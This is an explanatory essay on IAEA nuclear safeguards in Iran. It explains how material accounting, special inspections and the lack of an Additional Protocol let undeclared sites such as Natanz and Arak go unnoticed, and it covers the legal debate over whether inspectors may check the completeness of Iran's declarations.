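# Why nuclear safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed Iran's undeclared sites

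## The treaty, the inspectors and the sites in question

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Iran accepted them in an agreement that came into force on 15 May 1974, and inspectors worked at a range of Iranian facilities from the mid-1970s on. On 21 and 22 February 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Iran and saw two uranium enrichment plants at Natanz that Iran had never declared. One was a nearly finished pilot plant, and the other was a commercial-scale plant with room for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

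The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to its governing board that June, lists the Iranian facilities under safeguards. There were ten in September 2002 and five more by June 2003, two of which existed only as plans. So almost three decades of inspection had missed a large part of Iran's programme. This was partly because Iran had broken its agreement, but Iran also had no duty to show inspectors some of the work they had missed.

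### The treaty and the agency

Iran has a safeguards agreement because it belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. At least 190 states have joined. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members meet this definition: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member, including Iran, is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

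The treaty is a bargain between the two groups. In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons". Under Article III they also accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* explains, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. No article forbids a member to enrich uranium. An enrichment plant at Natanz was therefore not a breach in itself. Whether Iran was in breach depended on what it was required to tell the inspectors about the plant, and when.

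Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty, to promote nuclear energy and to control it. The agency later took on checking compliance with the treaty. It is based in Vienna and answers to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. It is fairly small for what it does. Around 2020, it had about 270 safeguards inspectors and spent roughly 148 million euros a year on verification worldwide.

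The IAEA has no power to punish. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), the Director General reports a breach to the Board, which calls on the state to put it right and informs the UN Security Council. The Security Council may then impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, order military action. The paper also cites a declaration of November 1945 in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that a nation bent on aggression would not make atomic weapons.

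### The safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. By early 2020 there were 175 such agreements, which follow the IAEA's model document, INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement is INFCIRC/214. The state's declaration consists of reports on its imports, exports, stocks and movements of nuclear material, and design information, which describes each nuclear facility so that the IAEA can plan its inspections.

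Inspectors have to establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state reported is true, and complete, meaning that the state reported everything it had to. Correctness is much easier to check, since inspectors can go to the declared places and measure what is there. To check completeness, they need a reason to look elsewhere and the right to do so.

Most duties in the agreement depend on nuclear material. A building that has no uranium or plutonium, and is not due to receive any, generally falls outside the agreement, even if it is clearly part of a nuclear programme.

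The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state may add to its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in 1997, six years after the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, which also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A state with a Protocol in force must declare more, and inspectors may visit more places. Iran had no Protocol in February 2003.

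The difference had practical effects almost at once. When the IAEA asked to visit a workshop in Tehran and take samples to test for traces of uranium, Iran at first declined, arguing that only a state with a Protocol in force had to allow such visits and sampling. The IAEA had based its request on Iran's stated policy of transparency, which suggests it did not think its ordinary inspection rights entitled it to enter. In the same report, ElBaradei told the Board that without a Protocol the agency had only a limited ability to give credible assurances that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

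### Enrichment, plutonium and heavy water

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel containing a few per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent.

Conversion turns uranium concentrate from the mill into the chemical forms that later steps need. The most important is uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when warmed. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands of them. In the kind of laser enrichment that Iran tried, the operator vaporises uranium metal and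 tunes a laser to a colour that only uranium-235 atoms absorb. Those atoms lose an electron, and an electric field can then pull them out of the vapour.

A weapon can also be made from plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Chemists can dissolve the irradiated uranium behind heavy shielding and separate out the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Heavy water, which has deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, slows neutrons but absorbs few of them, so a state with a heavy-water reactor can run it on natural uranium and produce plutonium without enriching uranium.

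All of these techniques have civilian uses, but the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the particular concern when nuclear power spreads, because they also produce the material for a bomb.

### The places

What Iran had done, and where, came out in stages during 2003. The IAEA set it down that November in a longer report, again entitled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Five places matter most:

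- Natanz, in central Iran: the pilot plant, planned for about 1,000 centrifuges, and the much larger commercial plant.
- Arak, south-west of Tehran: a plant for making heavy water, under construction in 2003, and a planned 40-megawatt research reactor that would use it.
- The Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran: a company site where Iran made centrifuge parts and later tested centrifuges with uranium gas.
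- The Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre: the place where Iran stored and processed uranium that it had imported in 1991.
- The Tehran Research Reactor, at the same centre: a reactor under safeguards in which Iran also irradiated uranium without reporting it.

Media reports made Natanz and Arak public in August 2002, and the US Department of Energy credits a dissident organisation with exposing Natanz. At the IAEA's General Conference the following month, ElBaradei asked Iran's vice-president to confirm the reports. The two agreed on a visit, which did not take place until February 2003.

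### Timeline

- 15 May 1974: Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement comes into force.
- 1991: Iran imports about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium and does not report it.
- 1997: The IAEA's Board approves the model Additional Protocol.
- August 2002: Media reports describe nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak.
- 21–22 February 2003: Iran declares the two Natanz plants during ElBaradei's visit.
- 10 November 2003: Iran accepts the text of a Protocol and promises to act in accordance with it from then on.
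- February 2006: The Board reports Iran's case to the UN Security Council, and Iran stops applying the Protocol.
- January 2016: Iran applies the Protocol again, under the nuclear deal it had reached with six powers in July 2015.
- February 2021: Iran stops applying it for the second time.
- 12–13 June 2025: Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The next day Israel begins a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joins.
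- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack Iran again.
- 13 November 2026: The IAEA reports that it still has no access to the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025.

Iran could stop applying the Additional Protocol twice because it had never ratified it. VOA's *Iran Officially Informs IAEA It Will Agree to Tougher Nuclear Inspections* (2003) reported on the day of the November promise that the Protocol would come into force only once Iran's parliament approved it, and parliament never did.

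In 2003 the inspectors could visit the facilities Iran had declared but did not know what else there was, whereas in 2026 they cannot get into plants they know well. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Inspectors have not verified Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent since the June 2025 bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under the threat of further attacks, but that it remains committed to its safeguards obligations. It is still a member of the treaty, though an Iranian lawmaker said in November that several bills for leaving it were ready and awaited a decision, as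 the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

Iran declared its enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have learned little about it because they have not been able to visit. They had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

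### Undeclared, with and without a duty to declare

"Undeclared" means only that Iran had not reported something to the inspectors. Whether Iran had to report it varies from site to site.

Iran never had to declare some of the sites. A heavy water plant handles no nuclear material, so it is not a nuclear facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The list of locations annexed to the IAEA's November 2003 report marks the Arak plant "Not subject to Safeguards Agreement". A workshop that only makes centrifuge parts is also outside the agreement.

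Iran did not yet have to declare some other sites. From 1976 until 26 February 2003, its detailed arrangements with the IAEA set the deadline for design information at 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. The commercial plant at Natanz was clearly not due yet, since Iran did not intend to start installing centrifuges there until early 2005. The pilot plant is harder to excuse. Iran put uranium gas into the first centrifuge there on 25 June 2003, so the design information was due by 27 December 2002, eight weeks before ElBaradei arrived. Even so, the IAEA did not include the Natanz plants in the failures it listed in June and November 2003. Four days after ElBaradei's visit, Iran accepted a stricter rule, which the Board had requested in 1992, requiring it to give the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decided to build a facility.

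Iran concealed the rest in breach of its agreement. It should have reported the 1991 uranium when it arrived and declared the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, which received it, but it did neither until 2003. In its findings that November, the IAEA added centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric, laser enrichment experiments and the separation of a small amount of plutonium to the list of breaches. By then Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges and 12 on lasers.

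A building could move from one category to another. Kalaye Electric was outside the agreement while it made parts, but came under it once Iran fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there. The Tehran Research Reactor was under safeguards all along, but Iran hid one of the ways it used the reactor.

Better inspection under the 1974 agreement might have caught the imported uranium or the tests at Kalaye Electric. It would not have put the Arak plant on Iran's list of declared facilities, because Iran had no duty to declare it. Iran also had no duty to declare the commercial plant at Natanz until it accepted the new rule. The IAEA needed different rules to learn of those two plants from Iran itself.

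## How inspectors account for declared nuclear material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors compare them with what is actually there, much as auditors check a company's stock. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out this procedure and was the model for Iran's agreement. Its paragraph 29 makes accounting the main safeguards measure, with seals and cameras in a supporting role.

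### From the initial report to the yearly balance

The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material that has to come under safeguards. Under paragraph 62, the report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement comes into force. Iran's agreement came into force on 15 May 1974, so its report had to list its stocks as of 31 May and was due by 30 June. The IAEA then opens an inventory for the whole country and updates it from later reports and its own checks.

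Paragraphs 7 and 32 require the state to run a national system of accounting and control. The state's own staff weigh, sample and record the material, and inspectors always start from their figures. The IAEA should make full use of this work and avoid repeating it unnecessarily, but it must also verify the findings with independent measurements.

The state gives the IAEA design information for each facility. Under paragraph 43, this covers the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the path nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator accounts for that material. Inspectors may visit to check the description. The IAEA uses it to divide the plant into material balance areas, where staff can measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves and, when necessary, all the material inside. A plant may have one such area or several, depending on how complicated it is.

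The operator keeps records for each area for at least five years. Whenever the amount of material changes, the state must send the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month, under paragraph 63(a). Increases include imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium formed in a reactor, while decreases include exports, shipments, discarded waste and accidental losses. The last measured stock, adjusted for all these changes, gives the book inventory, which is the amount that should be present.

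The operator periodically has to measure the nuclear material actually present. The IAEA (1983), in *IAEA Safeguards*, set the minimum at one complete physical inventory a year. This is fairly easy at a reactor, where inspectors mostly count fuel assemblies. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the material into a form that staff can measure accurately. That often took more than seven to ten days, and most operators were reluctant to do it more than once or twice a year.

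The state submits a material balance report within 30 days of the inventory. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, check the instruments, obtain duplicate samples and make their own measurements.

Between inspections, seals and cameras help inspectors keep relying on measurements they have already made, though they don't measure the material themselves. An intact seal on a store indicates that nobody has opened it, so inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. In the early 1980s, the IAEA pointed pairs of tamper-proof film cameras at ponds of spent reactor fuel, and an inspector looked through the film every two or three months for signs that someone had removed fuel.

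### The formula

The yearly balance for each area comes down to one line of arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The book inventory is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments, and the closing stock is what staff find when they measure. For example, a hypothetical plant that starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,800 has a book inventory of 10,200 kilograms. Its staff measure a closing stock of 10,190.

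10,000 + 5,000 − 4,800 − 10,190 = 10 kilograms

Somebody may have taken the 10 kilograms, or they may never have existed, because all four figures are measurements and each is slightly wrong. In 1983 the IAEA put the uncertainty in plants handling loose material at around 1 per cent of the amount measured. Suppose that each of the four figures has an independent standard error of 1 per cent, or 100, 50, 48 and 102 kilograms. The standard error of the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 159 kilograms. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from a gap of 10 kilograms whether any material is missing, since measurement error could just as easily have produced a surplus.

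If the errors were a hundred times smaller, the standard error would be 1.6 kilograms. A gap of 10 kilograms would then hardly ever occur by chance, so inspectors would want an explanation. This is why paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

The same arithmetic shows how large a loss must be before inspectors can expect to notice it. In 1983, when deciding how many samples to take, the IAEA aimed for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a less than 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Suppose inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for the invented balance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 520 kilograms with the 1 per cent errors.

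If the state also processes 1,000 kilograms of uranium in an undeclared building, the declared plant's accounts do not change. The plant still starts the year with 10,000 kilograms, receives 5,000 and ships 4,800, and staff still find 10,190 at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is still 10 kilograms. Even perfect instruments would not reveal the other uranium, because the undeclared building is not in any material balance area.

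If the operator had secretly taken the 1,000 kilograms out of the declared plant, the closing stock would have been 9,190 kilograms and the gap 1,010 kilograms. That gap is more than six times the standard error, even with the poorer measurements.

Secret work therefore affects the balance only if material passes between the secret site and a declared one. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA designed its checks around such transfers, looking for material that had left a declared plant or should not have been there. It also recognised that a state might run an entirely separate programme, which it thought inspectors could not detect with the methods they had.

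### Significant quantities and timeliness

How much 10 kilograms matters also depends on what the material is. The IAEA uses a significant quantity, the amount from which it cannot exclude that a state could make one nuclear weapon. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction. Each material also has a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity has gone. Carlson and colleagues give these values:

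| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |

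Ten missing kilograms of plutonium would be more than enough for a weapon by this measure. Ten kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent contain 0.4 kilograms of uranium-235, about half a per cent of a significant quantity. The 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium that Iran imported in 1991 were less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

Accounting works worst at large plutonium plants, where the stakes are highest. A measurement error of 1 per cent at such a plant can exceed 8 kilograms. Carlson and colleagues write that in the biggest reprocessing plants accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. The IAEA tries to compensate with cameras, seals and more frequent partial inventories, and at some plants it keeps inspectors on site continuously.

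The timeliness goals are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In 1983, the IAEA estimated that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that was already metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumed that the state had already built and tested the other parts of the weapon.

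The goals also assume that the state may have secret plants where it can process the material it diverts. A one-year goal for low-enriched uranium makes little sense otherwise, since the state would have to enrich the material further or irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium. So the IAEA took secret plants seriously, but mainly as places where declared material might end up. The goals don't help detect uranium that a state never declared, because each goal's period begins when material leaves a declared place.

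Iran's unverified 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The goal is to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to verify it for 17 months because they had no access.

### Where inspectors may go

INFCIRC/153 provides for two ordinary kinds of inspection. Under paragraph 71, the IAEA makes ad hoc inspections to check the state's initial report and any changes since then, and to identify nuclear material leaving or entering the country. Until the IAEA and the state have agreed on detailed arrangements, inspectors checking the initial report may go wherever that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. This access is fairly broad, but it still starts from what the state has reported.

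Once the arrangements are in place, the IAEA relies mostly on routine inspections. Inspectors compare reports with records, verify the location and quantity of the material, and look into the causes of any gap in the balance. Paragraph 76(c) gives them access "only to the strategic points" named in the arrangements, and to the records. The IAEA selects these points while studying the design information. They include places where staff weigh material or where a camera is installed. Together, they should provide all the information inspectors need about the declared material under normal conditions. Inspectors on a routine visit have no right to enter the rest of the plant or other buildings nearby. For wider access, the IAEA needs a special inspection, which it must first discuss with the state.

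The state has other protections too:

- **Effort:** Paragraph 78 tells the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that will do the job. For reactors the ceiling is 50 inspector-days a year each, added up across the country.
- **Notice:** The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice at plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some routine inspections unannounced.
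- **People:** The state may object to particular inspectors and may send officials to accompany the ones it accepts. If it keeps refusing inspectors, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

Inspectors also don't account for all uranium. Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures begin when material pure enough, and of the right composition, for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports such material. Before that point, the state doesn't have to draw up a material balance, but it must report imports, and exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for non-nuclear use.

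A state could therefore mine and mill its own uranium and stockpile impure concentrate without inspectors measuring any of it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) point out in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the state would still have no right to use the stockpile for weapons. But the IAEA could not tell from its accounts if some were missing, because it would have no figure for the stockpile.

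### Why the drafters focused on material

In April 1970, a month after the non-proliferation treaty came into force, the IAEA's Board set up a committee to work out the new agreements. About 50 states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to Vestergaard's *The History of the Starting Point* (2016). Bytchkov and Carlson, drawing on a 1984 study of the negotiations, write that the committee wanted to preserve independent verification by the IAEA and to make the treaty more acceptable by simplifying the inspections that came with it.

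Safeguards concentrated on nuclear material because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it, and because inspectors can detect and measure it far more easily than poison gas or bacteria. The IAEA's older agreements covered particular items, which could include reactors, equipment and heavy water as well as uranium. The newer agreements covered all nuclear material but no longer covered heavy water or equipment in their own right, so Iran's agreement did not cover the Arak plant.

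The other reasons had more to do with what governments would accept. The treaty calls for safeguards that do not hamper economic development, and its preamble favours checking the flow of material at certain strategic points. INFCIRC/153 repeats both ideas and adds that inspectors must not interfere unduly with the running of plants. To limit costs, paragraph 6 recommends that the IAEA use random sampling and concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle closest to weapons material.

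The rules also protect commercial secrets. Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state may insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on the state's premises. If a process step is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special material balance area around it, so that inspectors can account for the step by measuring what goes in and what comes out.

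Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, found that governments made a series of compromises to protect their political and economic sovereignty. They knew this could weaken the safeguards system but thought an imperfect system was better than none. Analysts in the 1940s had considered the same basic approach, in which inspectors try to detect diversion from national nuclear programmes, and rejected it as too weak.

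Another assumption was that governments would find secret plants by their own means, such as intelligence, and tell the IAEA. Carlson and colleagues quote a 1983 article by H. Gruemm in the IAEA's own *Bulletin*, which argued that states would never accept "a kind of international police organization" roaming around in search of hidden plants, and that they had other sources of information besides the IAEA's reports. This shows how people around the agency justified the system a dozen years later, but it is weaker evidence of what the drafters themselves believed.

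The drafters left some room for other methods. Bytchkov and Carlson recount that an early version of paragraph 28 set the aim of measuring material unaccounted for. The committee changed this to the timely detection of diversion, a broader aim that inspectors could also pursue with seals, cameras and later techniques.

### What accountancy does well

Accounting makes it hard to take a large amount of material from a declared plant unnoticed. When material moves between two areas, it appears in the records of both, and the state has to report any difference between the amounts shipped and received. An operator who hides a theft in one set of records may have to falsify another, and the inspectors' own samples could still reveal it. The IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, because paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". This leaves the state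 to provide a convincing explanation.

The checks pick up small errors. In 1982, the IAEA made almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. It wrote the following year that it found numerous anomalies each year, mostly minor ones such as printing mistakes and instrument failures, and had resolved them all. It had found no diversions in two decades. This is reasonable evidence that inspectors notice when the records and the material disagree, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a government trying hard to deceive them, since they had no confirmed case to learn from.

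Deterrence may be the larger benefit of material accounting. The IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a government seeking nuclear weapons would choose another route over diverting material from its declared plants. It identified two other routes for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government could withdraw on three months' notice, which would alarm other governments, or it could break the treaty by building a separate fuel cycle outside safeguards. The second route is slow and expensive, because the state has to obtain uranium and process it at every stage without drawing on its declared stocks. But if it keeps the two programmes separate, its declared accounts will still balance.

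## Correct declarations and complete declarations

If a state's declared accounts balance, its declaration is correct, meaning that what it reported is true. The declaration is complete only if the state also left nothing out, which balanced accounts cannot show.

Suppose a state declares a reactor with 60 fuel assemblies and a store with 3 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors count 60 assemblies and weigh 3 tonnes, so the declaration is correct. But the state has also imported 500 kilograms of uranium and keeps it in a laboratory it has never mentioned to the IAEA. The state had to report that uranium, so the declaration is incomplete even though its figures are right. If the laboratory only made centrifuge parts, which the safeguards agreement doesn't cover, the declaration would be complete.

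Inspectors test correctness against a list. If the operator has replaced three of the 60 assemblies with dummies and inspectors examine 20 chosen at random, they have about a 71 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. They can raise that to 100 per cent by examining all 60, provided their instruments can distinguish dummies from real assemblies. They would still learn nothing about the laboratory. Nobody can draw a random sample from places missing from the list, so inspectors can't calculate a similar figure for completeness. They need a reason to look at the laboratory, such as an exporter's record of the shipment.

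Bytchkov and Carlson write that both tests rest on the assumption that a breach leaves signs inspectors should be able to detect, so if they find none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. This is reasonable at a declared plant, where inspectors know what signs to look for and where. Across a whole country, inspectors may find no signs only because they did not look in the right place.

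### How Iraq's programme stayed hidden

The model agreement covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but for two decades inspectors worked plant by plant. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, they aimed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of safeguarded material from a given facility. They also looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities, especially research reactors, where an operator could irradiate extra uranium, but they did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

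The IAEA also judged its own performance this way. Carlson and colleagues recount that by the 1980s it was reporting each year how far inspectors had met their goals at safeguarded facilities. It made a few checks across the whole country, such as matching reports of shipments between plants and watching for operators who borrowed material from one plant to cover a gap at another. But these checks only compared declared sites with each other, so a government could run a secret programme even while inspectors met all their goals.

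After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, which had the same kind of safeguards agreement as Iran. Inspectors found that Iraq had developed ways to enrich uranium, experimented with reprocessing and worked on designing a nuclear weapon, without declaring any of it.

The IAEA still had no procedures for detecting a separate programme of this kind. Carlson and colleagues explain that the agency could in principle have asked for a special inspection, but it had no information pointing to a particular place. The main obstacle in Iraq was therefore that inspectors did not know where to look, rather than a lack of legal power.

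On 18 July 1991, the IAEA's Board condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. The following June, it dealt with a much smaller case in Romania, where the former regime had secretly reprocessed a little plutonium in 1985. Routine inspections had uncovered neither case. Iraq's undeclared work came to light because of a war, and Romania's new government reported the 1985 reprocessing itself.

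The Board then began to ask for checks on completeness. In September 1991, it told the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of the inventory of South Africa, which had just accepted a comprehensive agreement. In February 1992, it reaffirmed that the IAEA could make special inspections anywhere in a state with such an agreement if it had reason to believe the state was carrying out unreported nuclear activities.

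The IAEA still needed a way to get information that would give it a reason to inspect a particular site. Its Director General, Hans Blix, had told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could roam a whole country "in a blind search" for hidden plants. He wanted the IAEA to make better use of the information it already had and to accept outside information, including from the press and intelligence services. Blix acknowledged that people might offer such information for their own purposes, so the IAEA would have to examine it critically, but he thought refusing it would be a worse mistake.

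### The special inspection in North Korea

North Korea was the first big test of this approach. When inspectors checked its initial report of nuclear material, their findings did not match the report and suggested that North Korea had produced undeclared plutonium.

Satellite images from a member state's intelligence then helped the IAEA identify two undeclared sites in North Korea that appeared to store nuclear waste. The IAEA wanted samples of the waste because they could show whether North Korea had done undeclared reprocessing and, if so, how much. It did not suspect that North Korea was hiding plutonium at the sites.

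Paragraph 73(b) of the IAEA's model agreement allows inspectors to make a special inspection if the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Paragraph 77 requires the two sides to consult at once. In February 1993 the Director General invoked this procedure with North Korea, but the country refused to let inspectors in.

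The case went to the Board, which adopted a resolution without a vote on 25 February, deciding that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent". The phrase comes from paragraph 18, which lets the Board call on a state to act without delay, even if the state has started a formal dispute.

North Korea did not comply. On 1 April, the Board invoked paragraph 19, found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and reported North Korea to the Security Council. The Board did not need to show that North Korea had built a weapon, or even that any plutonium was missing.

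The procedure took the case from a Board resolution to the Security Council in five weeks, but it did not get inspectors into either site. *IAEA's Integral Role in Ending the Iranian Nuclear Crisis* (Hibbs and Heinonen, 2012) uses North Korea to argue against limiting the IAEA's authority to check whether Iran was hiding nuclear activities. The case partly supports this argument, because inspectors confined to what North Korea declared could not have asked to see the waste. But it also shows that this authority achieves little when a government is willing to refuse and accept the consequences.

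The IAEA has rarely used special inspections since, perhaps because of the rules that govern them. Under paragraph 77, inspectors obtain the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the question goes to the Board or to arbitration, unless the Board decides that the matter is urgent. The IAEA also normally tells the state during their consultations when inspectors will arrive, which gives a government time to remove anything it wants to hide.

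To request a special inspection, the IAEA also needs to name a place, which usually means having good information already. The request is close to a public accusation. If inspectors found nothing, the IAEA would probably have more trouble persuading the Board the next time.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, called for a special inspection in Syria in November 2010 because Syria was reluctant to give inspectors access to information, people and sites. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013), a blog post that quotes him, argued that officials and specialists misunderstood the nature and legal character of special inspections. Two decades after the North Korean case, experts still disagreed about special inspections, the IAEA's main tool for looking beyond a state's declaration.

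### Whether the agreement already covers completeness

They also disagreed about whether the IAEA should check that a state's declaration is complete when the state has no Additional Protocol. If the IAEA had no authority to do so, Iran could have refused to discuss any site it had not declared.

The IAEA's case starts with paragraphs 1 and 2 of the model agreement. The state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means its uranium, plutonium and thorium. The IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to that material. Neither paragraph limits safeguards to material the state has declared. When governments negotiated the text, one proposed limiting inspectors to material a state had reported, and the others rejected the idea.

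Several later paragraphs fit the broader reading:

- Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion of material "required to be safeguarded". A state cannot remove uranium from this category by failing to report it.
- Paragraph 73(b) allows special inspections when the IAEA lacks the information to fulfil its responsibilities. These include ensuring that safeguards cover all the material in paragraph 2.
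- Under paragraph 76(a), the early inspections that check the initial report can lead inspectors to a place the state did not list.

Paragraph 76(a) is the weakest of these for a country like Iran, because the right it grants lapses once the strategic points are agreed. It shows that the drafters expected inspectors to visit some undeclared places, but it is of little use to inspectors decades later.

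The drafters included the word "peaceful" because the treaty allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion, for which a state can arrange with the IAEA to suspend safeguards. The word does not exempt a secret weapons programme, since a state could then escape inspection by breaking the treaty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) agrees with the IAEA that comprehensive safeguards agreements empower the agency to detect undeclared activities as well as diversion.

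Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, set out the opposing case in *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2012). He points out that the IAEA must apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms describe a limited process of checking a state's reports at agreed strategic points. Joyner concludes that the IAEA may only investigate whether declared material has been diverted.

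He also asks why governments negotiated the Additional Protocol if the IAEA already had this authority. They designed the Protocol to help inspectors look for undeclared activities, so he infers that they did not think the 1970s agreements covered such work.

Joyner then challenges the IAEA's evidence. From 2010, the agency's reports on Iran carried a footnote stating that the Board had confirmed the broader reading many times, citing the record of a meeting on 30 March 1995 as an example. The Board was discussing Programme 93+2, the reforms that led to the Protocol. Its chairman read out a summing-up, which stated that safeguards should be designed to verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". The Philippine delegate complained that the chairman had consulted only some members, Brazil's did not want to prejudge the reforms, and China's objected to some wording. The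 meeting ended without a vote.

Joyner argues that even a vote would not have settled the matter, because Iran's agreement is a treaty between Iran and the IAEA, and one party cannot decide alone what it means. Article 22 provides for arbitration if they disagree. He also denies that Security Council Resolution 1737, adopted in 2006, enlarged the IAEA's mandate. He argues that the resolution at most obliged Iran to ratify the Protocol, and that the IAEA could not use the Protocol's powers until Iran had done so. Joyner concludes that Iran was in full compliance with its safeguards agreement in 2012, since the IAEA had confirmed that none of the declared material had been diverted.

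Some governments have taken a similar position. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how member states challenged the IAEA's authority to check for undeclared activities during a dispute over the state-level concept, the practice of assessing a country's nuclear programme as a whole. In a diplomatic note published by the state news agency IRNA (2024), Iran maintained that it had "complied fully" with its obligations, a claim that is much easier to defend if compliance depends only on declared material.

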